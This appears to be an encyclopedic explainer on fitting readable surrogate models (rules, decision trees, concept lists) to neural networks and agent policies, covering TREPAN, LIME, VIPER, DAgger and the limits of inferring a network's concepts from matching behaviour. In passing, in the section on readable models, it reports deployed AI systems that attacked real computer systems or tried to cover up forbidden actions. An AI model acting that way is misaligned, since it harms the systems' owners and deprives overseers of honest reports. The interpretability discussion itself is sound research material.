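# Explaining neural networks by fitting cognitive and rule-based models to their behaviour

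## What it means to explain a network with a symbolic model

A symbolic surrogate is a readable model that researchers fit to the behaviour of a neural network, called the target network, in order to explain it. The surrogate may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short computer program. People can read the surrogate but not the target network, so if the two give the same answers, they may take the surrogate's terms ("pedestrian near", "path blocked") as an account of what the network responds to. The method has existed since the 1990s, and the main dispute is whether matching answers justify this conclusion about the network.

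### Networks, policies and symbols

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a camera image enters as a list of numbers. Layers of simple units, or neurons, multiply those numbers by weights, add up the results and pass them on, until the last layer produces an output such as a label, a word or an action. During training, a program repeatedly compares the outputs with the desired ones and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, without anyone writing down a reason for a particular weight.

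When a network controls an agent, such as a robot or a player in a game, researchers call its rule for choosing actions a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from each state (the agent's situation at a given moment) to either one action or a probability for every available action.

An engineer can look up every weight in a network and repeat every multiplication, and still not know why it produced a particular output. One reason is the network's size. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that a doctor who opened up a diagnostic system would find millions of weighted parameters, far more than human short-term memory can hold. Another reason is that weights, unlike the symbols for mass and velocity in a physics formula, have no clear counterparts in the world,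 as *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) observes. A single weight may also contribute a little to the output on many unrelated inputs.

The parts of a symbolic model stand for something. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a complete example, a list of three rules that a learning algorithm found in Florida criminal records. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A judge can check each condition against a case file and object to it.

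Researchers disagree about how unreadable neural networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons have a recognisable job and that researchers misread early evidence that seemed to show otherwise. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main job. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Even if Cammarata is right, someone would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine in one decision. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of this, but it now prioritises work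 likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A short description fitted to a network's behaviour therefore remains appealing.

### The common procedure

A delivery robot at a street crossing might use a network that takes in camera images and outputs one of two actions, go or stop. An engineer who wants to know how the network chooses between them has two rules as candidate surrogates for it: "always go", and "stop if a pedestrian is near, otherwise go". The steps are the same whatever form the surrogate takes.

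1. Choose a vocabulary, the set of named concepts and actions that the surrogate may use. Here it contains "pedestrian near", "go" and "stop". The network receives pixels, so the engineer must also supply some way of deciding whether a pedestrian is near in a given image.
2. Collect behaviour. The engineer can record what the robot does on its ordinary rounds, or can query the network, which means choosing an input and noting the answer. Queries can include scenes that the robot would seldom meet.
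3. Fit the surrogate, by searching the permitted rules for the one that best reproduces the collected answers.
4. Read it. The surrogate's named distinctions, its categories, now serve as the proposed explanation.
5. Check it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs.

The first step, choosing the explanation's concepts, limits what the explanation can express. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation whose only concepts are the presence or absence of image patches cannot express what that classifier does, however well it is fitted.

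The fitting step has a standard mathematical form. With f for the target network and g for a candidate surrogate, the version in Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, comes to this:

minimise, over all g in G,  L(g, f) + λ · R(g)

G is the family of models under consideration, for instance all decision trees that use the chosen vocabulary. L(g, f) measures disagreement. When the outputs are actions or labels, it can be the share of collected inputs on which g and f differ. R(g) measures complexity, such as the number of conditions in a rule list or leaves in a tree. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily complexity is penalised. For the closely related problem of learning a readable model directly from data, Rudin explains that at λ = 0.01, a further condition is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage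 point.

In an invented example, one rule list has 5 conditions and disagrees with the network on 8% of inputs, while another has 12 conditions and disagrees on 3%. Each list's score is its disagreement rate plus λ times its number of conditions, and the lower score is better. At λ = 0.01 the short list is preferred, because it scores 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13 and the long one scores 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15. At λ = 0.001 the scores are 0.085 and 0.042, so the long list is preferred. The network is the same in both cases, so the choice of explanation depends partly on λ, which reflects how much detail the researcher is willing to read.

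The formula also contains no correct answers, because the surrogate's task is to match the network, including its mistakes. If the robot drives on when it should stop, a good surrogate also gives "drive on" as its output.

Most surrogates match their target only approximately, and only on the inputs that were tested. Vidal and Ferry contrast these with surrogates that must match the original on every possible input. One such method finds the smallest single decision tree that gives the same outputs as a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote. Even for random forests, this search is computationally hard. The prospects are worse for neural networks. Oh cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exact is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. A readable surrogate for a large network will therefore probably disagree with it on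 some inputs.

### Three claims of different strength

Suppose the rule "stop if a pedestrian is near" matches the robot's behaviour well. The engineer might then make at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is the behaviour claim, that the surrogate predicts what the network does. It requires evidence that the two agree on fresh inputs, drawn from the conditions to which the claim should apply. If they were compared only on dry afternoons, for example, their agreement supports a claim only about dry afternoons.

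The category claim is the stronger claim that the network itself draws the distinctions the surrogate names. Matching behaviour cannot establish this, because many things vary together in ordinary data. For example, pedestrians at this crossing might step out only when their light is green. A network that reacted to the green light, and had nothing in it corresponding to pedestrians, would then stop exactly when the rule predicts. Rudin describes the same problem in a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce a score that uses only age and criminal history. ProPublica's conclusion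 therefore did not follow, though it could still be true.

The engineer can rule out one rival explanation by staging a scene with a pedestrian and a red light, but others remain. For example, the network may respond to anything upright that moves. Stronger evidence comes from inside the network. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept off the network's internal activity. If a probe can recover "pedestrian near", that activity contains the information, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this does not show that the network uses it. The next test is to alter the activity and see whether the robot's action changes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such interventions as a partial remedy for the weakness of probes.

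A finding about the robot's network should also come with a control, the same test run on an untrained copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a brain-scanning study that used standard statistics and found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

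The strongest claim is the mechanism claim, that the network reaches its output by the steps the surrogate describes. The rule suggests that the network registers a pedestrian, then judges the distance, then chooses to stop. A network could contain a pedestrian category and still work differently, for example by estimating the time to collision with every object in view and stopping when any estimate falls too low. To support the mechanism claim, the engineer would have to find each intermediate step in the network, change one, and observe the effects that the rule implies on later steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of "just-so stories", explanations that happen to fit a network's behaviour on some inputs but are not faithful to how it works. Even a surrogate that matches the original model on every input can work differently. The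 single tree that replaces a random forest always gives the same answer as the forest, but it follows one path, while the forest takes a vote among many trees.

### How much a surrogate covers and what it is fitted to

The robot rules are global surrogates, because they are meant to hold for the whole policy. A local surrogate covers one decision and its near neighbours. The best-known method for making one is LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. To explain why a classifier gave a text a certain label, LIME makes many copies of the text with words removed, runs the classifier on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The result is a short list of words that counted for or against the label. In one of their examples, a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but the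 explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

A local surrogate is useful for explaining a network's behaviour near one input, but it only hints at the behaviour elsewhere. Features that matter near one input may not matter near another, and vice versa, so a collection of good local surrogates does not make a global one. For example, a surrogate fitted around a single crossing at dusk might depend on headlights, which play no part at noon.

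Methods also differ in what information they use. Some use only inputs and outputs. Saulières calls these model-agnostic because they treat the agent as a black box and would work on any other agent, including one that outsiders can reach only through a company's website. Others use the network's parameters or internal activity, so they require access to the network itself and often depend on how its designers built it. Inputs and outputs can be enough to support the behaviour claim, but the other two claims are about the inside of the network.

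### Why not use a readable model from the start?

A surrogate describes a network that still makes the decisions, so the description can be wrong. This problem doesn't arise with a model that is readable from the start, because that model makes the decisions itself. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should build readable models and stop trying to explain unreadable ones.

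Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary, while one that matches it incompletely is wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect, and a user who cannot tell which one has little reason to trust any of them. As in the COMPAS case, a surrogate may also name the wrong features even where its predictions are right. Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. The three-rule list described above predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good readable model exists.

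This is hard to answer where such a model exists. It also now applies more widely, because Madsen and colleagues have trained a language model, Steerling-8B, whose predictions pass through named concepts by design. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

But a new readable model does not explain an old unreadable one. Companies have already deployed large networks, and some have done things that need explaining. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident need to understand the network that did it, and a better-designed successor would not provide that information. For some tasks, there is also no readable model as good as the unreadable one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends readable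 models by default but makes an exception where there is no practical way to create one.

Defenders of surrogates also argue that an approximation can be useful. Hatherley and colleagues note that human experts' stated reasons often fail to match the process behind their judgments, and that people rely on them anyway. They argue that a surrogate can give users functional understanding, which means knowing how the output would change if the input did. Oh accepts approximate explanations if their limits are stated and they are tested empirically. These arguments answer Rudin on the behaviour claim, where a 10% error rate should be measured and reported, and the errors located if possible. They are much weaker support for the category claim, because a defendant who is told that race raised a risk score is owed more than a correct prediction of the score.

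### From rule extraction to program search

Experts were writing decision rules for computers by hand in the 1970s, and Rudin traces research on interpretable machine learning back to at least the early 1990s. TREPAN, an early landmark that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. LIME followed in 2016, and Oh dates a surge in after-the-fact explanation methods from 2017. Around the same time, researchers turned to agents that learn by trial and error. In Saulières's survey of work up to 2024, seventeen of the studies that fit a readable surrogate to such an agent's policy use decision trees, nine use graphs such as state machines, five use programs, two use rules and two use equations. Other researchers have borrowed surrogates from psychology, including the cognitive architecture ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, and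 equations first devised to describe how people choose between gambles. By 2026, automated systems were writing and testing candidate programs.

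## Choosing the concepts the surrogate may use

The choice of vocabulary, made before fitting, is an assumption about the network. A search over rules built from "pedestrian near" and "light is green" will return the best available rule about pedestrians and lights, even if the network responds to neither.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, offer a way to state how much a list of concepts leaves out. They define a concept as a function that gives each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and C(x) the values of all the listed concepts on that input. Their completeness error is then

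min over η of the root-mean-square difference between f(x) and η(C(x))

where η can be almost any function, however complicated. They apply the measure to concepts extracted from inside a network, but the logic also holds for a list that somebody wrote by hand. If two inputs have the same concept values and the network treats them differently, every surrogate that uses the list must be wrong on at least one of them. Better fitting can't repair that.

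### Where the concepts come from

Traditionally, an expert supplies the concepts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) learns logical rules from an agent's behaviour, starting from user-defined concepts for the actions and the main features of the environment. The StarCraft study described in the section on ACT-R also uses an expert's list. Such concepts are easy to read and usually matter for the task. But experts know how people do the task, and the network may do it differently.

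Experts must also define each concept exactly, which is hard because the right definition can vary between tasks. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, compare the meaning of "left of" in three Atari video games. In Kangaroo, the player should count as left of a ladder only when standing on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, height makes no difference. In Skiing, the term should refer to the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags.

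When the agent lives in a simulator, researchers can read the concepts from the program's memory. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine Atari games, taking each object's type, position, size, colour and orientation, and computing relations such as distance and speed. This takes little computation and is almost free of errors, but it covers only what the program stores as objects, which leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. It also can't be used for a robot on a real street, where there is no such memory to read. The memory can also be more exact than the picture the network receives, as in Pong, where the ball flickers on the screen.

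A third option is to train a classifier for each concept, using examples that a person has sorted into "present" and "absent". This works for any concept a person can point to, but the result depends on the examples. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled photographs. The main concepts behind the label "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, but were plaything and road with the other. Many concepts were also harder to learn than the labels they were supposed to explain. For example, "bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", so the network probably does not recognise a bathroom by first finding a toilet.

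Language models are now an easier source of concepts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) turns each concept into a question about the input, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient, and fits a simple weighted formula to the answers. But the concepts a language model suggests may not fit the data. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), some concepts based on the class names never appeared in the photographs, and others duplicated each other. The system revised its list four times before settling on nine concepts.

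Shindo and colleagues take a general definition of "left" from a language model and let training adapt it to each game. The agent scores worse if it must stay too close to the definition, but if it has too much freedom, the concept may drift until it no longer means left. In a surrogate, this drift would do more harm than the lower score, because people would still read "left" in the ordinary sense.

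### Explaining why another plan would fail

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, let the person who wants the explanation supply the concepts it uses. Their system answers questions of the form "why not do this instead?" about an agent that plans a sequence of actions. It needs access to the agent's model of the task, which can be a simulator or a neural network, so it can try out actions and see what happens.

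One of their examples comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game of platforms and ladders. The agent plans to climb down, jump over a skull and reach a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping.

1. The user names some concepts, such as "skull on left" and "on a ladder", and provides examples of game states with and without each one. The system trains a classifier for every concept and adds the opposite of each ("skull not on left") to the list.
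2. The system runs the user's plan in the agent's model. If the plan works at least as well as the agent's own, the agent can switch to it. Here it fails, at the action "move left".
3. The system lists every concept that was absent at the moment of failure. Each is a candidate for the missing precondition, meaning a condition that has to hold for the action to work.
4. It takes random walks from states in the two plans and tries "move left" wherever it arrives. If the action works while a candidate is absent, the system deletes that candidate. "On a ladder" goes as soon as the agent manages to walk left across open floor.
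5. It returns a candidate that survived: "move left" failed because "skull not on left" was false. If no candidate survives, it signals that the concept list is incomplete.

A plan can also work but cost too much. Suppose the user proposes attacking the skull, an action that the researchers added for illustration. For an action a and a set of concepts K, the system estimates

lowest cost(K, a) = min { cost of a in state s : every concept in K holds in s }

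The system starts with at most one concept for each step of the user's plan, and allows more until the lowest costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. Its answer here is that attacking costs at least 500 when the skull is on the left. That minimum is based only on the states the system sampled, so the answer would be false if attacking cost less in an unsampled state with the skull on the left.

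Classifiers make mistakes, and a single one can delete the true precondition at step 4. This happened to Sreedharan and colleagues with some of their less accurate classifiers, and the system was left with no candidates at all. They therefore replaced deletion with a running probability. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and q the share of all states in which the concept is present. A true precondition is always present when the action works, while an irrelevant concept is present only with its usual frequency q. So if the action works and the concept is present, then with a perfect classifier

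new p = p / (p + q(1 − p))

If p starts at 0.5, one success raises it to 0.83 for a rare concept (q = 0.2) but only to 0.53 for a common one (q = 0.9). If the classifier errs 1% of the time in either direction and marks the rare concept as absent when the action worked, p falls from 0.5 to about 0.012. The researchers dropped a concept only when its probability fell below 0.01, so they would keep this one after the first such reading and drop it after a second.

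They tested the method on four failing plans in Montezuma's Revenge and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the right precondition or cost in every case. Its confidence averaged about 0.50 for three of the Montezuma plans, whose preconditions were common concepts. It was 0.86 for the fourth plan and above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs.

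These are recovery tests, since the researchers knew the right answers. They had also written the Montezuma concepts and made sure the list covered the failures. For Sokoban, they asked students who had played the game to name concepts, and got 25 for one version and 38 for another. That is a fairer test of whether ordinary users would supply the right concepts, though Sokoban is a very simple game.

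In the user study, 19 of 20 students preferred the missing precondition to a plain statement of which action had failed. For costs, the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation, but the appendix reports 14, which would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second experiment measured performance in a version of Sokoban where players had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. After each forbidden move, 23 participants saw the missing precondition and 25 saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights the regions important to an AI player. Participants shown the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those shown the saliency map, although the highlighted regions always included the switch.

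So naming the condition helped people learn the rules of the game, but the experiment did not ask them to predict what an agent would do. The explanations show why the user's plan is worse according to the agent's model of the task. They reveal how the agent chose its own plan only if the agent reasons correctly from that model. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it does, and warn that if it doesn't, the explanation could lead people to trust it undeservedly.

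### Correlated and missing concepts

A wrong candidate can survive step 4 if it happens to be present whenever the action works. This is a practical worry because many of the concepts the Sokoban players supplied were correlated, and some described the same thing. A wrong candidate that survives also stops the system from signalling that its list is incomplete.

Suppose the delivery robot's network stops whenever the pavement is wet, but the engineer doesn't know this and offers the surrogate only two concepts, "pedestrian near" and "umbrella visible". The pavement is wet in 40 of 100 recorded scenes. Umbrellas appear in 38 of the wet scenes and 2 of the dry ones, while pedestrians are equally common in both. The rule "stop if an umbrella is visible" therefore matches the network in 96 scenes (38 stops and 58 goes), and the engineer concludes that the robot watches for umbrellas. But on a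 sunny morning when street cleaners have wet the pavement and nobody has an umbrella, the robot stops at every crossing, and the rule wrongly predicts that it will go.

If the list had included "pavement wet", the search would have found a rule that matched all 100 scenes. If it had contained only "pedestrian near", no rule could have matched more than 60, and the engineer would have known that a concept was missing. Including the umbrella concept is worse than leaving it out because it makes the missing concept harder to notice. If umbrellas had appeared in exactly the wet scenes, even a complete list would not have shown which of the two concepts the network used, for the same reason as with the pedestrians and the green light.

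Delfosse and colleagues found something similar in Pong, the table-tennis video game. The final stage of their agents was a readable decision tree over named concepts, and it showed that one agent placed its paddle by the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so their positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, both this agent and ordinary deep networks dropped to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested sensible play.

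The researchers solved the problem by removing the opponent's paddle from the concept list, after which their agent learned to play with or without a visible opponent. This worked because the agent bases its decisions on the listed concepts. Removing a concept from a surrogate, however, changes only the description of the network. If someone assumed that a good player watches the ball, and so left the opponent's paddle off the list, the surrogate would probably match the deep network very well in ordinary games but explain its moves incorrectly.

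A longer list reduces the risk of a gap, but people find long lists harder to use. Participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 and 57% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. Another remedy is to leave part of the model unnamed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds variables for whatever the named concepts miss, which recovers accuracy lost to an incomplete list. In a surrogate, an unnamed part would raise fidelity without explaining anything more, though its size would indicate how much the named concepts leave out.

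With real data, it is hard to know whether a list of concepts is complete. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial datasets in which a known rule connects concepts to labels. One example contains pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type. Researchers can remove a concept from such a dataset and see what a method does without it.

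### Human words or new ones

All these methods use words that people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such words are not enough, because humans and machines use different concepts to make sense of the world. They cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players, and a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

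They also argue that familiar words encourage confirmation bias. Researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but it may not, and a new word would remind readers of that.

One objection is that people can describe any new concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but reply that the description could be long and clumsy, like having to define "house" every time one mentions a house. This argument is about convenience and is weaker than their title suggests. Convenience still matters for surrogates, though, because one well-chosen new concept might replace a dozen conditions in a rule list.

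They create a new word for a language model by training the numbers that represent the word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Two of their three experiments used such words to convey human concepts to the model: the length and the variety of its answers. Only the third tried to convey a model's concept to people, as an explanation must. They trained a word on answers that the model Gemma had itself scored highly, then asked Gemma for answers that were extremely good, or extremely not good, in this new sense. Gemma scored these answers 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average, respectively. The word had therefore captured some of Gemma's standard, but a person would still have to study the answers to learn what the standard was.

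A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), gives each side some support. The researchers trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked the model to describe each word's meaning in English and used the description in place of the word. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour and the descriptions 83%, so ordinary English did nearly as well. But the researchers had chosen concepts that already had English names, which made success likely. They also found English words with an unexpected effect on the model. A person who saw "lack" in an explanation would not guess that it meant brevity, but asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16, and the effect carried over to another model, Gemini.

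In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems should communicate with people in human symbols, whatever representations they use internally. They expect a machine's own concepts to differ from ours, but think the system should do the translating because the communication should serve people. The alternatives they consider are for people to learn the machine's internal representations, which they call a poor way to design our own future, or for both sides to exchange raw images and recordings, which they think demands too much effort from people. They expect any initial list of concepts to be incomplete and want systems to notice this and ask for more. They also concede that human vocabulary may be insufficient for explaining a superhuman system, which might then have to teach people new concepts.

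The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear, and the choice between them depends on which claim the surrogate has to support. Human words are good enough for the behaviour claim if the surrogate predicts well, including on inputs that separate correlated concepts. The warning from Hewitt and colleagues applies to the category claim, because a familiar word can make people believe that the network shares their concept before anyone has looked inside it. New words have the drawback that people must learn to apply them, and the learners in the AlphaZero study were among the best chess players in the world.

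## Learning rules, trees and state machines from a network's answers

Once researchers have chosen a vocabulary, they have to find the rules, tree or state machine that best reproduces the network's behaviour. Unlike scientists who study patients or voters, they can invent any input and have the trained network label it with almost no effort. TREPAN queries a classifier on made-up cases. VIPER queries an agent's network to find out what it would have done in situations that only the surrogate reached. Methods for networks with memory query them on whole sequences.

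### Growing a decision tree from queries

A decision tree is a flow chart in which each internal node holds a test, such as "is a pedestrian near?", and each leaf holds an answer. A standard learning program builds the tree from the top, choosing the test that best separates the classes, then repeating this within each branch. But each test leaves fewer examples in each branch. If every test halves them, a thousand examples at the top shrink to about eight at a node seven levels down, which is a poor basis for choosing the next test.

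Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gets round this by having the network label as many new examples as the program needs.

1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf where a further test could raise fidelity most. For each leaf n, the program computes f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree.
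3. Invent inputs that would arrive at this leaf and have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 examples to work with. The program draws the value of each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the leaf.
4. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by adding conditions, which gives a test of the form "at least m of these n conditions hold".
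5. Split the leaf. Query the network again to see whether nearly all inputs in each new branch get the same answer. If they do, the branch ends there. If not, it joins the queue for further splitting.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

Step 2 makes the growth "best-first". Suppose 40% of inputs reach leaf A, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach leaf B, where it agrees 50% of the time. A scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and B scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands B first, even though fewer inputs reach it.

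The tests in step 4 make the tree much smaller. If the delivery robot's network stops whenever at least two of "pedestrian near", "light is red" and "road is wet" hold, TREPAN can write this as one node, while a tree that tests one condition at a time needs five. Rules that count conditions also suit neural networks, because a neuron adds up weighted inputs and responds when the total is high enough. Earlier methods that could only join conditions with "and" typically produced rule sets far too complex to read.

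Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree (C4.5) | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes (TREPAN) |
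|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees fitted to the network were smaller and more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. On the protein task, the ordinary tree had 155 internal nodes and TREPAN's had 10, although TREPAN's tests are longer. Craven and Shavlik measured readability by size and did not test the trees on readers.

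On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the test cases, although their accuracies differed by only 3 points. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right in about 8.7% of cases and the tree alone in about 5.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree classified more than half of those cases correctly instead of reproducing the network's errors. The tree was a good model of promoters, but it would have been little help to someone who wanted to know where the network goes wrong.

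Because the program draws most features independently in step 3, its queries also break up the correlations found in real data. This helps separate concepts that normally occur together, such as the umbrella and the wet pavement. But it also produces patients and DNA sequences that could never exist, and the tree may use some of its 15 nodes to describe how the network treats them.

### Agents and compounding error

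Unlike a classifier's answers, an agent's actions affect its next input. If the delivery robot turns left, its next image shows the street on the left. This can lead to what researchers call compounding error in a surrogate fitted only to recordings of the network. Suppose the surrogate copies the network almost perfectly but once drifts towards the kerb. The network never did this, so the recordings contain no example of how to get back. The surrogate is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it still further from its training data.

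In the worst case, a surrogate never recovers from its first mistake. If it has a 1% chance of making that mistake at each step, it will spend an average of 37 of the first 100 steps off course, compared with one if it recovered immediately. When a run is short enough that any mistake is unlikely, the expected number of steps off course is about ε·T²/2, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples that number.

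The usual remedy is a 2011 algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). As *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes it, DAgger repeatedly runs the current surrogate in the environment and retrains it on the new data together with all the earlier data. The labels always come from the network, so when the surrogate drifts to the kerb, the next surrogate is trained on the action the network would have taken there.

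DAgger gives every disagreement the same importance. VIPER, introduced by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gives more to states where a wrong action would be expensive. It needs an estimate of Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. V(s) is the total to expect if the agent follows the network from the start. The weight of a state is then

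w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible action. Many training methods produce Q along with the policy. For those that don't, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action.

1. Run the network in its environment and record the states it visits, with its action in each.
2. Draw a new training set from all the data so far, choosing each state with a probability proportional to w(s).
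3. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard program.
4. Run the tree in the environment, label every state it visits with the network's action, and add these to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (80 rounds in the Pong experiment), and keep the best tree.

Suppose the robot's expected total on an empty pavement is 10 if it goes and 9 if it stops, while with a pedestrian in front of it the totals are −90 and 9. The weights are 1 and 99. If only 1% of the recorded states contain a pedestrian, about half of the resampled set will. Without the weights, the rule "always go" would match the network's choice in 99% of states, and a program that favours small trees might well return it.

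Bastani and colleagues also prove that, with weighting, the surrogate's total reward falls short of the network's by at most about T·ε, where ε is now the weighted training error. The corresponding bound for DAgger is u·T·ε, where u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose. When a single mistake can lose all later reward, u grows in proportion to T, and the bound grows with T². This comparison makes VIPER look slightly better than it is, because the weighted error already includes the reward lost through mistakes. The advantage therefore appears only if the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. The proof also requires a kind of learner other than decision trees, so it gives no guarantee for VIPER itself.

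VIPER worked well in practice. In the Atari game Pong, the network won every point, scoring the maximum of 21, and so did a VIPER tree with 769 nodes. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) earned the full reward. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous movements, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

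### Equal reward and different behaviour

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check for safety, so a tree only had to perform as well as the network. An explanation has to describe what the network does. In one of their theoretical examples, the network walks left along a corridor and takes a turning near the end to collect a prize. One surrogate also walks left but misses the turning and gets nothing. Another walks right and collects a slightly smaller prize at the other end. The first surrogate disagrees with the network at only one step. The second performs better and has the lower weighted loss, but it disagrees at nearly every step, so it is useless as a description of the network's behaviour.

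The same thing happens in cart-pole, in a milder form. A three-node tree can keep the pole up, which shows that the task needs only one test. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), the network in its experiment held the pole steady at the vertical, while the tree fitted to it switched between fixed pushes whenever the pole crossed a threshold, so the pole kept rocking within a narrow range. Someone who read only the tree would expect the network to rock the pole too.

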